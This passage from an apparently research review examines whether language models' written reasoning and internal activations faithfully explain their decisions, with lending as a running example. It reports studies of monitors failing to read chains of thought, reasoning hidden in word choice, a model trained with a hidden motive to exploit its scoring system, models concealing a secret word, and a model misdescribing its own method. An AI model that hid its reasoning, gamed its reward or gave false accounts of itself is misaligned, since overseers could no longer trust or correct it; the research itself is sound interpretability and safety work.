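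Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 partly by looking up roughly what two numbers of that size add up to. When asked how it got the answer, it falsely said that it had used the school method of adding digits and carrying the one. But it gave this explanation after answering, so the example is weak evidence about chains of thought.

Zaman and Srivastava also argue that chains of thought are incomplete rather than unfaithful. The hint test classified at least 80% of the chains of thought from their three small models as unfaithful. They then sampled many chains of thought for each question. The chance that at least one of 16 would mention the professor's hint was close to 90% for one model but below 50% for the other two. Extra samples made little difference for hints hidden in metadata.

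The 90% figure is less reassuring for someone who gets only one explanation, such as a loan applicant. A model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its attempts would still mention it at least once in 16 attempts about 89% of the time.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) offers a better defence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that a model can use a hint like "the answer is C" without writing about it, because the hint takes no working out. The researchers therefore made clues that did need working out, such as "the length of this Latin phrase plus 4,002", and paired them with mathematics problems that the model had failed ten times out of ten. A correct answer then had to come from the clue, and for the hardest clues the model had to write out steps to decode them. In 21,272 such runs, the researchers found only three in which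 the text plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue.

METR's standard is lenient. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", and the model writes that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, and then adds 7. This text passes because it includes the steps, even though the stated source is false. When METR required the text to mention the clue, the models were not reliable even on complex clues. METR also used an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues, which might have made them mention the clues more often.

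The experiment therefore shows that models write down work they can't do otherwise, but not that they give their reasons for doing it. If a language model has to add up a year of irregular income, the sums will probably appear in its chain of thought. A bias against the applicant's postcode requires no such working, so it could leave no trace in the text. This seriously limits the text's use for detecting discrimination.

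Even when a model needs its written reasoning to reach an answer, that reasoning may not reveal what a reader is looking for. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports cases in which a monitor read such reasoning and still failed.

### Useful for prediction, but not necessarily faithful

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measured how much a model's own explanations help others predict its answers. The model judged, for example, whether a patient had heart disease and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer for a real patient who differed in at most two recorded facts, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

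$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}.$$

If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, the score is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the scores of 18 leading models ranged from 11% to 36.5%. By task, scores were lowest for moral dilemmas (6% on average) and highest for diabetes predictions (42.8%). Using the models' chains of thought instead of their explanations led to the same conclusions.

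The researchers then replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The score fell in all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This is evidence that a model's explanations contain some information about that model that other models' explanations lack. But the drop was only about 5% to 12% of the original score, so most of the predictive value came from a sensible account of the answer that another good model could also have written.

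Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but swerved when the men and women changed places.

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is whether a particular reader, human or machine, can use what the model wrote to detect a particular behaviour.

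In one experiment, researchers gave a model factual questions along with a false claim about what an expert thought. A second model, which had access to the correct answers, was right about whether the claim had changed the answer in all 22 test cases. But a rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so this result is not evidence about the reasoning. In a larger selection, 73% of the chains of thought mentioned the expert. This shows that they acknowledged the claim, but not that it affected the answer in the way they described.

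Even a perfectly faithful chain of thought would be of little use to a reader who can't tell good reasoning from bad. Li and colleagues asked a jury of three models to grade analyses of security flaws in computer code, and gave the jury the reference answers. For one model's analyses, the jury's grades were exactly right 42% of the time, while grading every analysis "correct" would have been right 53% of the time.

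### Training models to describe themselves

Training models to reason at length already seems to help. Barez and colleagues cite a comparison by Chua and Evans in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time and DeepSeek-V3, which lacks this training, only 7%. Other researchers have trained for faithfulness directly. Arcuschin and colleagues summarise several attempts:

- Turpin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to mention influences on their answers, which reduced undetected unfaithfulness from 88% to 6%.
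- Hase and Potts (2026) trained models with altered versions of questions, and the accuracy of monitors reading the reasoning rose by 35 percentage points.
- Swaroop and colleagues (2025) used a method that needs no human labels and improved faithfulness by 3.4 points.

These figures show that training can change how much a model discloses, but they don't show which method is best because they measure different things. Zaman and Srivastava warn that developers could end up teaching models to mention hints instead of describing their reasoning more accurately. For example, a model could learn to write "the professor's opinion influenced me" whenever a professor appears in the question.

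A fairer test is whether the improvement extends to influences that the training didn't cover. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) proposes training a model on one type of explanation and testing it on others. Chua and colleagues (2024) found some encouraging evidence with a related method, which trains models to reason consistently whether or not a biasing cue is present. They trained on one type of bias and saw improvement on eight others. However, this method makes a model less susceptible to bias, and may not make it report the biases that remain.

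Unfaithful explanations may be hardest to fix on complex problems. Barez and colleagues report that when Tanneru and colleagues penalised inconsistent explanations during training, models often went back to plausible but unfaithful ones on such problems.

### What developers report

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. All three report how much better a monitor detects harmful behaviour when it can read the chain of thought. None reports a full set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but use different methods, and Google DeepMind doesn't systematically include faithfulness in its safety reports. A customer therefore can't use the published results to choose the model with the most faithful reasoning.

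Davies and Bearman recommend several tests because no single one is enough. Planted hints can expose reasons the model invented to fit an answer. Removing or altering reasoning steps can show whether the content of the text matters or writing it merely gives the model more room to compute. Rewording the text can show whether the model has stored information in its exact choice of words, where a human reader wouldn't see it.

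The recent trend is mostly unfavourable. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and found that the model can do many more tasks without a chain of thought. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, though its reasoning was still legible and informative. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its internal audits, but less of it in more powerful models.

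OpenAI's report weakens METR's defence. METR's reassuring result covers only tasks that a model can't do without written steps, and these tasks become fewer as models get better at working without such steps.

Outsiders often can't check the developers' figures, because developers may release only a summary of the chain of thought. Li and colleagues point out that a summary can remove hesitation and corrections and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. Davies and Bearman want developers to give the full text to qualified evaluators. Developers have reason to refuse, because competitors could train their own models on that text.

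### What longer reasoning costs

A model has to run once for every fragment it writes, so a chain of thought can take far more computation than the answer. If the answer takes 20 fragments and the reasoning takes 2,000, the model writes about 100 times as much as the answer alone. Sampling 16 chains of thought, as Zaman and Srivastava did, multiplies the computation by another 16.

Having a model reason for longer doesn't reliably make its written reasoning more faithful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found limited gains from greater reasoning effort. When Arcuschin and colleagues raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning budget from 1,024 tokens to 64,000, the rate of unfaithful pairs rose slightly. The model often declined to answer for lack of information when the budget was small, but sometimes invented reasons for a yes or a no when it was large.

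Developers can also use a smaller model that reasons for longer. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., OpenAI, 2025) found that such a model can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and that its behaviour is easier to monitor. But it uses more computation in total. For example, a model half the size that writes four times as much would need about twice the computation. A lender might accept the extra computation for a few disputed cases but not for every application.

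Herrewijnen and colleagues cite evidence that asking a model for an explanation can also reduce its accuracy. A lender can avoid this by recording the decision before asking for a justification, but then the justification can't have influenced the decision.

### Claims that a reader can check

Suppose the lender's language model writes, "There was no salary in four of the last twelve months, and I gave this more weight than the recent pay rise." Anyone with the bank statements can check whether the salary was missing in those months, but bank records can't confirm the claim about weight, which describes the model's own process.

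The checkable part of an explanation may be enough to judge whether an output is right. Barez and colleagues describe the view that a doctor can use a textbook argument to verify a diagnosis even if the model reached it by matching similar cases. That seems reasonable for one patient, provided the doctor does verify the diagnosis. But the textbook argument is a poor guide to how the model will diagnose the next patient, because it doesn't reveal that the model relied on matching cases.

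A check on a model's answer has to use something other than the model. Sarkar describes the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that the cases were real and available in legal databases. A search of those databases would have exposed the error. For the same reason, Sarkar recommends citations that users can follow, and suggests that systems warn users that a justification is not an account of how the model works.

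Someone who contests a decision needs to know what the model relied on, and a good argument for the result doesn't provide that. The lender can get closer by asking for a claim it can test. If the explanation is that the model would have recorded a stable income with a salary every month, the lender can add the missing salaries to a copy of the statements and run the model again, preferably several times. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* used such consistency checks and found that the results depended heavily on the model and the task. A lender should therefore test its own model on its own documents before sending such explanations to applicants.

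## Reading an explanation from a model's internal computation

Even if a language model's written reasons leave out a bias against an applicant's postcode, the bias must still pass through the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from this internal computation. It requires access to the model's internals and a lot of specialist work, and its most convincing results so far concern short prompts.

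### Why single neurons are hard to label

A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information from one position in the text to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each position. An MLP consists of many units called neurons. Most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, so researchers can't simply read the texts that activate a neuron and label it with one concept.

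Researchers think this happens partly because models represent more concepts than they have neurons, which is called superposition. Suppose a model reads a bank statement line by line and has only two internal values to record whether a line is about salary, rent or a loan repayment. It could use these pairs:

- salary: (1, 0)
- rent: (−0.5, 0.87)
- loan repayment: (−0.5, −0.87)

If each line is about only one of salary, rent and loan repayments, the pair of values always identifies which one. But neither value has a simple label of its own. The first is −0.5 for both rent and loan repayments, and the second distinguishes those two but is 0 for salary.

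### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks a list of activations $h$ down into features, which are units that it tries to make active only rarely. It computes

$$a=\phi(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}\,a+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The vector $a$ gives the strength of each feature, and $\phi$ sets weak features to zero. The second formula rebuilds the activations from the features. Training reduces the difference between $h$ and $\hat h$ while penalising active features, so the autoencoder learns to represent each input with only a few of its many features.

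For the bank statement, three features are enough, one for each direction. If $\phi$ replaces negative numbers with zero and the constants $b$ are zero, a line about rent gives feature strengths of 0, 1 and 0, and the autoencoder rebuilds (−0.5, 0.87) exactly. Each feature has a single meaning, unlike the two original values.

A transcoder has the same form but predicts an MLP's output from its input, so researchers can put it in the MLP's place and follow the computation from feature to feature. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, call both types interpretable replacement networks. Both types can be added to an existing model, unlike models trained to be sparse from the start.

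A person or another language model labels each feature later, by reading the texts that activate it and summarising what they have in common. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that training rewards accurate reconstruction from few features, whether or not anyone can interpret them. The usual test of a label is how well it predicts when the feature will be active. A wrong label can pass this test if it describes something closely correlated with what the feature responds to. For example, "salary" might fit a feature that responds to any large payment into an account.

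### Tracing a circuit from Dallas to Austin

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a way to find circuits in models that weren't trained to be sparse. It uses a cross-layer transcoder, whose features take their input from one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of all later layers. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on a prompt with transcoder features in place of its MLPs. Add error terms for everything the features fail to reproduce, and fix the attention patterns at their original values. The output then matches the original model's exactly.
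2. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later ones. A contribution is the earlier feature's strength multiplied by the weight of the connection, and all the contributions to a feature add up to its total input.
3. Remove features and connections that have little effect on the output. This typically leaves about a tenth of the features and reduces the amount of behaviour explained by 20%.
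4. Group related features by hand and name the groups.
5. Change the features in the original model and check whether its output changes as predicted.

The resulting map is called an attribution graph. Even after step 3, it often has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. In one example, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". It could have memorised that answer or worked out the state first. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The graph also had a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seemed to do both.

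The researchers then tested the graph on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it gave answers that weren't capitals. Finally, they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

The last result is the most convincing. Almost any damage to a model could stop it from answering "Austin", but it is hard to see why the swap would produce California's capital unless those features represented the state.

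Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Once trained, they could usually understand a graph within one to two hours, plus time for validation. In its summary of the work, Anthropic estimates a few hours of effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. If every attempt takes two hours, whether or not it succeeds, each satisfying account takes about eight hours of a specialist's time.

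### What the replacement leaves out

A replacement network only approximates the model. Ameisen and colleagues found that, without error terms, their largest transcoder for a small research model predicted the same next token (a word or part of a word) as the model on 50% of test prompts. They excluded prompts that the model got wrong or was very confident about, so agreement on ordinary text may be higher.

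The error terms make the outputs match on a single prompt, but nobody can interpret them. For a bank statement line about rent deducted from salary, the model could represent the line as the sum of its salary and rent directions, (0.5, 0.87). The three-feature autoencoder gives salary and rent a strength of 0.5 each, so it rebuilds only (0.25, 0.43), and the other half goes into the error term. The graphs also show what information attention moved from one position to another, but not why.

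Even if the outputs match exactly, the replacement may compute them differently. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found, in a toy model with a known circuit, that a cross-layer transcoder can turn a chain of several steps into a sum of one-step shortcuts, and that the usual penalties on active features can encourage this. In the Dallas example, such a transcoder could have hidden the Texas step completely. The Sacramento experiment is good evidence that the Texas step was real, but it doesn't show whether the model also used the direct path.

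### Different features for the same model

Another autoencoder might have a fourth feature for "rent deducted from salary", which would let it rebuild that line exactly with only one active feature. A researcher using it would report one concept where a researcher using the original would report two. The model's activations don't determine which list of concepts is right.

The same problem arises with real models. Ladner and Althoff cite one study in which sparse autoencoders trained on the same model and data learned different features. In another, autoencoders got similar label scores whether the language models they were trained on had random parameters or had been trained. A good label score is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model has learned. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found preliminary evidence that single-layer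 and cross-layer transcoders sometimes give sharply different accounts of the same behaviour.

Researchers may not always need a replacement network. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough to reproduce subject-verb agreement almost perfectly. This circuit was as small as those made from autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had produced neuron circuits about 100 times larger because they used the MLP's output, where the neurons' values are already mixed together. Arora and colleagues also found small groups of neurons that mapped a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by altering them.

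Neurons are part of the original model, so this method has no reconstruction error. But even a small circuit can be hard to read, because someone still has to label the neurons, and a neuron that helps with verbs in one sentence may do something unrelated in another.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, suggest looking for what stays the same across descriptions. They cite evidence that individual features change from one autoencoder to the next, while the larger subspaces they occupy are reproducible. An engineer who wants to repair a fault can use any description that leads to a successful repair. The differences between descriptions are a bigger problem for an auditor who wants to know whether a model represents applicants' ethnicity, because a feature for ethnicity that is missing from one autoencoder might appear in another.

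### How labels change when the wording changes

Ladner and Althoff tested whether the most active features stay the same when a sentence is reworded. They used nine replacement networks for models from five families, and reworded sentences in three ways:

- replacing one content word with a synonym;
- replacing all the content words before the position they were examining;
- having a language model rephrase the whole sentence.

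The Jaccard index compares the 20 most active features before and after. It is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one. If 10 of the 20 features are in both lists, the index is 10/30, or 0.33. The table gives averages over each model's layers.

| Model | Replacement network | One word | All content words | Whole sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
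| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

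With GPT-2's autoencoder, changing one word in a sentence replaced about 9 of the top 20 features, and rephrasing the whole sentence replaced about 15. In one example, the top features for a sentence about cultivating a pathogen were about biological cultures, but after a small change in wording they were about workplace culture. A safety auditor who relied on the feature labels would have blocked the first version and allowed the second.

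However, some of the change may come from GPT-2 rather than the replacement network, and the overlap figures alone can't separate the two. GPT-2 predicted a different next token for 21% of the sentences with one word changed. In those cases, a faithful replacement network should probably show different features too.

Ladner and Althoff also measured the replacement's errors directly. For each word in a sentence, they defined a region of internal values that includes all of the word's synonyms. They then used a verifier, the kind of program that proves sufficient reasons for small networks, to calculate a limit on how far the replacement could differ from the model anywhere in that region. For GPT-2, these limits were substantial in every layer and grew in later layers. They also found actual inputs with large differences, so the high limits weren't just a result of the verifier overestimating.

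They then retrained one of GPT-2's autoencoders to keep this limit low. The limit fell by about 90%, and the average number of active features fell by 81%, to about 14. But the verifier could prove for only two or three of the top 20 features that they would stay in the top 20 after rewording. Ladner and Althoff think this is because GPT-2 itself is fragile. Their conclusion that the training restores an interpretation safety auditors can act on seems premature, because most of the labels could still change. Each guarantee also covers only one layer, and the researchers can't yet combine them into a proof about the whole model.

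### Turning activations into sentences

Reading feature labels and graphs takes training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method, developed at Anthropic, that replaces the features with ordinary English. It uses two modified copies of the model. One, the verbaliser, takes the activations from one layer at one position in the text and writes a few short passages about them. The other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activations from those passages alone.

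The researchers first train both copies on summaries that Claude wrote of the text leading up to each position. They then reward the verbaliser for passages from which the reconstructor can rebuild the activations accurately, and train the reconstructor at the same time. They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}.$$

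Here $h$ is the original list of activations, $\hat h$ is the rebuilt one and $\bar h$ is the average over many texts. The score is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for perfect reconstruction. It was typically 0.3–0.4 after the summaries and reached 0.6–0.8 after the second stage. At 0.7, the squared error is 30% of the error from guessing the average.

To check whether the two copies had developed a private code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the passages, shuffled them and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the reconstructor was probably relying on the ordinary meaning of the text.

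The researchers also tested whether the passages describe something that affects the model's output. They had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, the verbaliser's text already mentioned a rabbit, which suggests the model had planned the rhyme. The researchers edited the text to be about a mouse, also changing "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. About half the time, the model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house". Some of the lines were odd, so the edit didn't always give the model a coherent new plan.

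### Why good reconstruction is not enough

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that a verbaliser's text could identify a set of activations while misdescribing what they do, since the reconstructor only needs to identify them. A passport number similarly identifies a person without describing them. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also notes that the training objective doesn't force the text to be faithful, and judges each claim in the text separately.

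Some evidence supports this objection. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested natural language autoencoders for Qwen3-8B throughout their training. All the test scores improved at first. Later, the texts became less likely to name a plausible method for a mathematics problem or indicate the period when a book was written, even as reconstruction kept improving. A better reconstruction score therefore doesn't guarantee a more useful explanation.

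The texts also contain invented details. In the couplet experiment, one text quoted phrases about a white jacket that weren't in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims about the input were common and that training didn't make them rarer. Claims were more reliable when they described general themes rather than specific details, or when they appeared at several positions. If a text names the wrong king when describing a passage about Korean history, anyone with the passage can spot the error, but a false claim about the model's plans or beliefs is much harder to check.

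Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of false claims by adding a short final stage of training in which another model rewarded true statements about the input and penalised false ones. When they used this reward throughout training, the texts became vague. The reward applies only to claims that someone can check, so it may not make claims about the model's reasoning more accurate.

### What natural language autoencoders have found

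Even an unreliable text can help researchers decide what to investigate. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the verbaliser's texts suggested that the model took the user to be a native Russian speaker long before it replied in Russian. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples with the prompt translated into English but the answer left in the original language. This is the best kind of evidence for the method because the researchers could confirm the hypothesis without relying on the text.

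Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a more systematic test. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive of exploiting known flaws in the system that scored its answers. This made it do odd things, such as put chocolate in recipes. An AI auditor then had to find the motive without seeing the training data. It succeeded 12–15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. The result also depended on the layer, as explanations from autoencoders trained on a later layer included some of the specific biases but not the scoring system.

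In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) ran an independent test on models trained to conceal a secret word. They gave the verbaliser the difference between each model's activations and the original model's, and recovered the word for most of the models.

Anthropic also uses the method to estimate how often Claude suspects, without saying so, that it is being tested. The texts showed signs of this on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test, and in less than 1% of real conversations. The difference suggests that some internal state distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but that state could represent an artificial-sounding prompt or a familiar test format rather than a belief about being tested. The percentages also depend on the counting rule. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 positions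 in each transcript and counted the transcript if the text at any one of them referred to a test, so the figures are better for comparing groups than for estimating how often the model suspects a test.

The method has done less well at showing what would have changed the output, which is the question that matters most to someone refused a loan. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B misleading hints and asked a judge to decide from the texts whether a hint had caused a wrong answer. Better designs and longer training barely improved the results. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a study in which several methods for reading activations, including this one, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Running the model with the edited prompt is more reliable and usually takes far less computation.

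### How much computation it takes

Training a natural language autoencoder requires training two copies of a language model. For Gemma 3 27B, a medium-sized open model, the second stage of training took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, or 576 processor-hours, and raised the score from 0.38 to 0.71. A developer has to train the autoencoder only once per model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that it often still works after the model is trained further.

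Reading the activations also takes a lot of computation, because the verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each position. To examine every position in a lender's 10,000-token file of bank statements, it would have to write about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the method impractical for longer texts, so researchers have to choose which parts to examine.

Bazzani and Mossing cut the number of readings by averaging activations over neighbouring positions. This made it easier to detect when a model was inventing a fact, because the signs of invention were spread across the whole passage. But it made a concealed word harder to find, because the signs of the word were mostly at one position. An investigator therefore needs some idea of what to look for before choosing how much to average.

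Transcoders also take a lot of computation to train, but once they are trained, a graph mostly takes the researcher's time.

### A source of hypotheses or a basis for assurance

Researchers disagree about what internal analysis is good for. Some want to use it mainly to generate hypotheses that specialists can test in other ways. Others hope it will eventually give good reason to believe that a model is safe. Critics doubt that current methods are reliable enough for either purpose.

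Hu and colleagues give the clearest account of what makes a hypothesis a well-supported explanation. The table rephrases their five principles as questions and applies them to the Dallas example.

| Question | Evidence in the Dallas example |
|---|---|
| Are features the right units? | Uncertain; Arora and colleagues got similar results with neurons in another model |
| Does the model use the information? | Yes; suppressing the Dallas features changed the answer |
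| What does the step do? | It represents the state; swapping Texas for California gave Sacramento |
| How do the steps depend on each other? | Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected those for naming a capital |
| What stays the same under other conditions? | The Oakland prompt gave a similar graph, but other types of transcoder might not |

The claim that Claude believes it is being tested has much less support. In experiments, the relevant signs increase and decrease as expected, but this doesn't establish which of several related concepts the activations represent.

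In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that safety measures based on behaviour alone aren't robust to sophisticated failures, such as a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. Internal analysis might help with assurance by revealing such a failure before it affects the model's behaviour. But they also say it is unclear whether current methods are good enough for this, and they list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks.

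Showing that a model is safe is difficult because it depends on not finding anything harmful. A researcher who traces one harmful mechanism and confirms it by experiment has learned something useful, even if the method misses most other mechanisms. To certify that a model has no harmful mechanism, the method would have to miss very little. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that failing to find problems would be only modest evidence that a model is safe. Formal verification could provide stronger guarantees, but so far it has covered only single layers of small models. Even a faithful replacement network could lack a feature for the dangerous behaviour.

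*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that the readable texts recreate the problem they were meant to solve, because they are also unverified explanations. It warns that regulators might accept a text as the model's own account of itself, or take the absence of any mention of a problem as proof that there is none. These are good reasons not to rely on the texts alone, but the texts can lead to findings that don't depend on them, such as the faulty training data behind the Russian answers. At present, the evidence best supports using internal analysis as a source of hypotheses.

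### Who can use internal explanations now

The developers of large models are in the best position to use these methods, because they have the parameters, the computing power and the specialists. Anthropic has used natural language autoencoders in pre-release safety tests of several Claude models. Outside auditors can do the same only if the developer gives them access.

Researchers elsewhere can study models with public parameters. Anthropic (2025) released its circuit-tracing software for such models, along with a website where anyone can create and explore graphs. According to Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen, several groups have built their own versions, and Anthropic's library supports small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have also released trained natural language autoencoders for several open models.

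A lender that runs an open model could hire a specialist to find out why the model keeps missing salaries paid in a foreign currency. The specialist could look for a cause in the model's activations, test it by changing those activations, and check whether the repaired model reads new bank statements correctly. Doing this for every refused applicant would take far too long, and most applicants would understand little from a graph with hundreds of features.

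## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Several checks can expose an unfaithful explanation before anyone relies on it. It makes sense to start with the crudest, because an explanation unrelated to the model isn't worth testing further.

### Randomising the model

A model's parameters hold everything it learned in training, so an explanation of what it learned should change if someone replaces them with random numbers. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used this idea to test methods that explain image classifiers with heat maps. They randomised the classifiers' parameters layer by layer, starting at the output, and counted a method as failing if its heat map hardly changed.

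Guided Backpropagation, which computes gradients but discards negative ones on the way back through the network, failed the randomisation test, as did Guided GradCAM, which builds on it. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks the outlines in a picture without using a model. Plain gradients passed. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After several rounds of randomisation, the pattern of positive and negative scores had changed completely, but the outline of a bird was still visible, so someone comparing the maps by eye could easily have missed the change.

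A companion test is to shuffle the labels in the training data and retrain the model. A lender could randomly reassign the labels "repaid" and "defaulted" among its past customers, retrain, and check whether the explanations still cite recorded defaults. If they do, the method would probably have cited defaults regardless of the training data.

A method can fail a randomisation test because of how the test is designed. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that if a picture contains only one object, a random network's map may highlight that object because there is nothing else to highlight. They therefore placed two pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a certain group. Guided Backpropagation then marked the espresso for the trained network and both pictures for a random one,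 so it passed. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, add that randomising only the later layers leaves the earlier ones intact. If the earlier layers pass on no information about a patch of grass, the grass stays irrelevant after the later layers are randomised, and a faithful map should still show that.

Passing the randomisation test proves very little. Binder and colleagues show that pure noise gets some of the best scores, because two sets of random dots don't resemble each other. They also found that Guided Backpropagation far outperformed plain gradients when they hid parts of the picture and measured the effect. The test can therefore give a reason to distrust a method, but it can't rank the methods that pass.

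The earlier warning that autoencoder labels can score about as well on a random language model as on a trained one comes from the same check. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested models with up to 7 billion parameters and found that the features still differed. In the later layers of trained models, features responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in the random copies mostly responded to one or a few. A random network preserves some information about the current word, which may explain the similar scores.

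*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomised part of the autoencoder instead. Fully trained autoencoders always rebuilt the activations better than the partly random ones. But they were significantly better at detecting a concept with a single feature in only 21 of 30 comparisons, and at editing the model's behaviour in only 20 of 30. With only three runs of each version, the tests could have missed some real differences.

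*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes making such comparisons routine. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond. Beating chance is too low a standard for an explanation of a neural network, because a method can beat chance even on a random network. It is more useful to measure how much better the method does on the trained network than on a random one.

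### Deleting the inputs that an explanation names

If an explanation says that certain inputs led to a decision, deleting them should weaken the model's support for it, and keeping only them should preserve it. Researchers measure these effects as comprehensiveness and sufficiency:

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=s(x)-s(x_{\text{without }R}),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=s(x)-s(x_{\text{only }R}).$$

Here $R$ is the set of inputs the explanation names, and $s$ is the model's score for its original decision. High comprehensiveness is good, and so is low sufficiency, despite the metric's name.

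For the toy lender's refused applicant, let $s$ be the chance of refusal, and let a deleted statement be equally likely to be true or false.

| Inputs named | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Stable income | 0 | 3/4 |
| Default | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Default and short history | 3/4 | 0 |

Both measures put the explanations in the right order. But longer explanations tend to do better on both, so a fair comparison between methods has to delete the same amount for each. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adjusts its tests of text explanations for this reason.

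The two measures can conflict when a decision has more than one sufficient reason. One example is the lender that refuses anyone who is bankrupt, and anyone with both a default and a short history. For an applicant with all three problems, "bankrupt" has perfect sufficiency because it guarantees the refusal. But its comprehensiveness is 0, the same as for an irrelevant input, because the default and the short history still lead to a refusal when the bankruptcy is removed.

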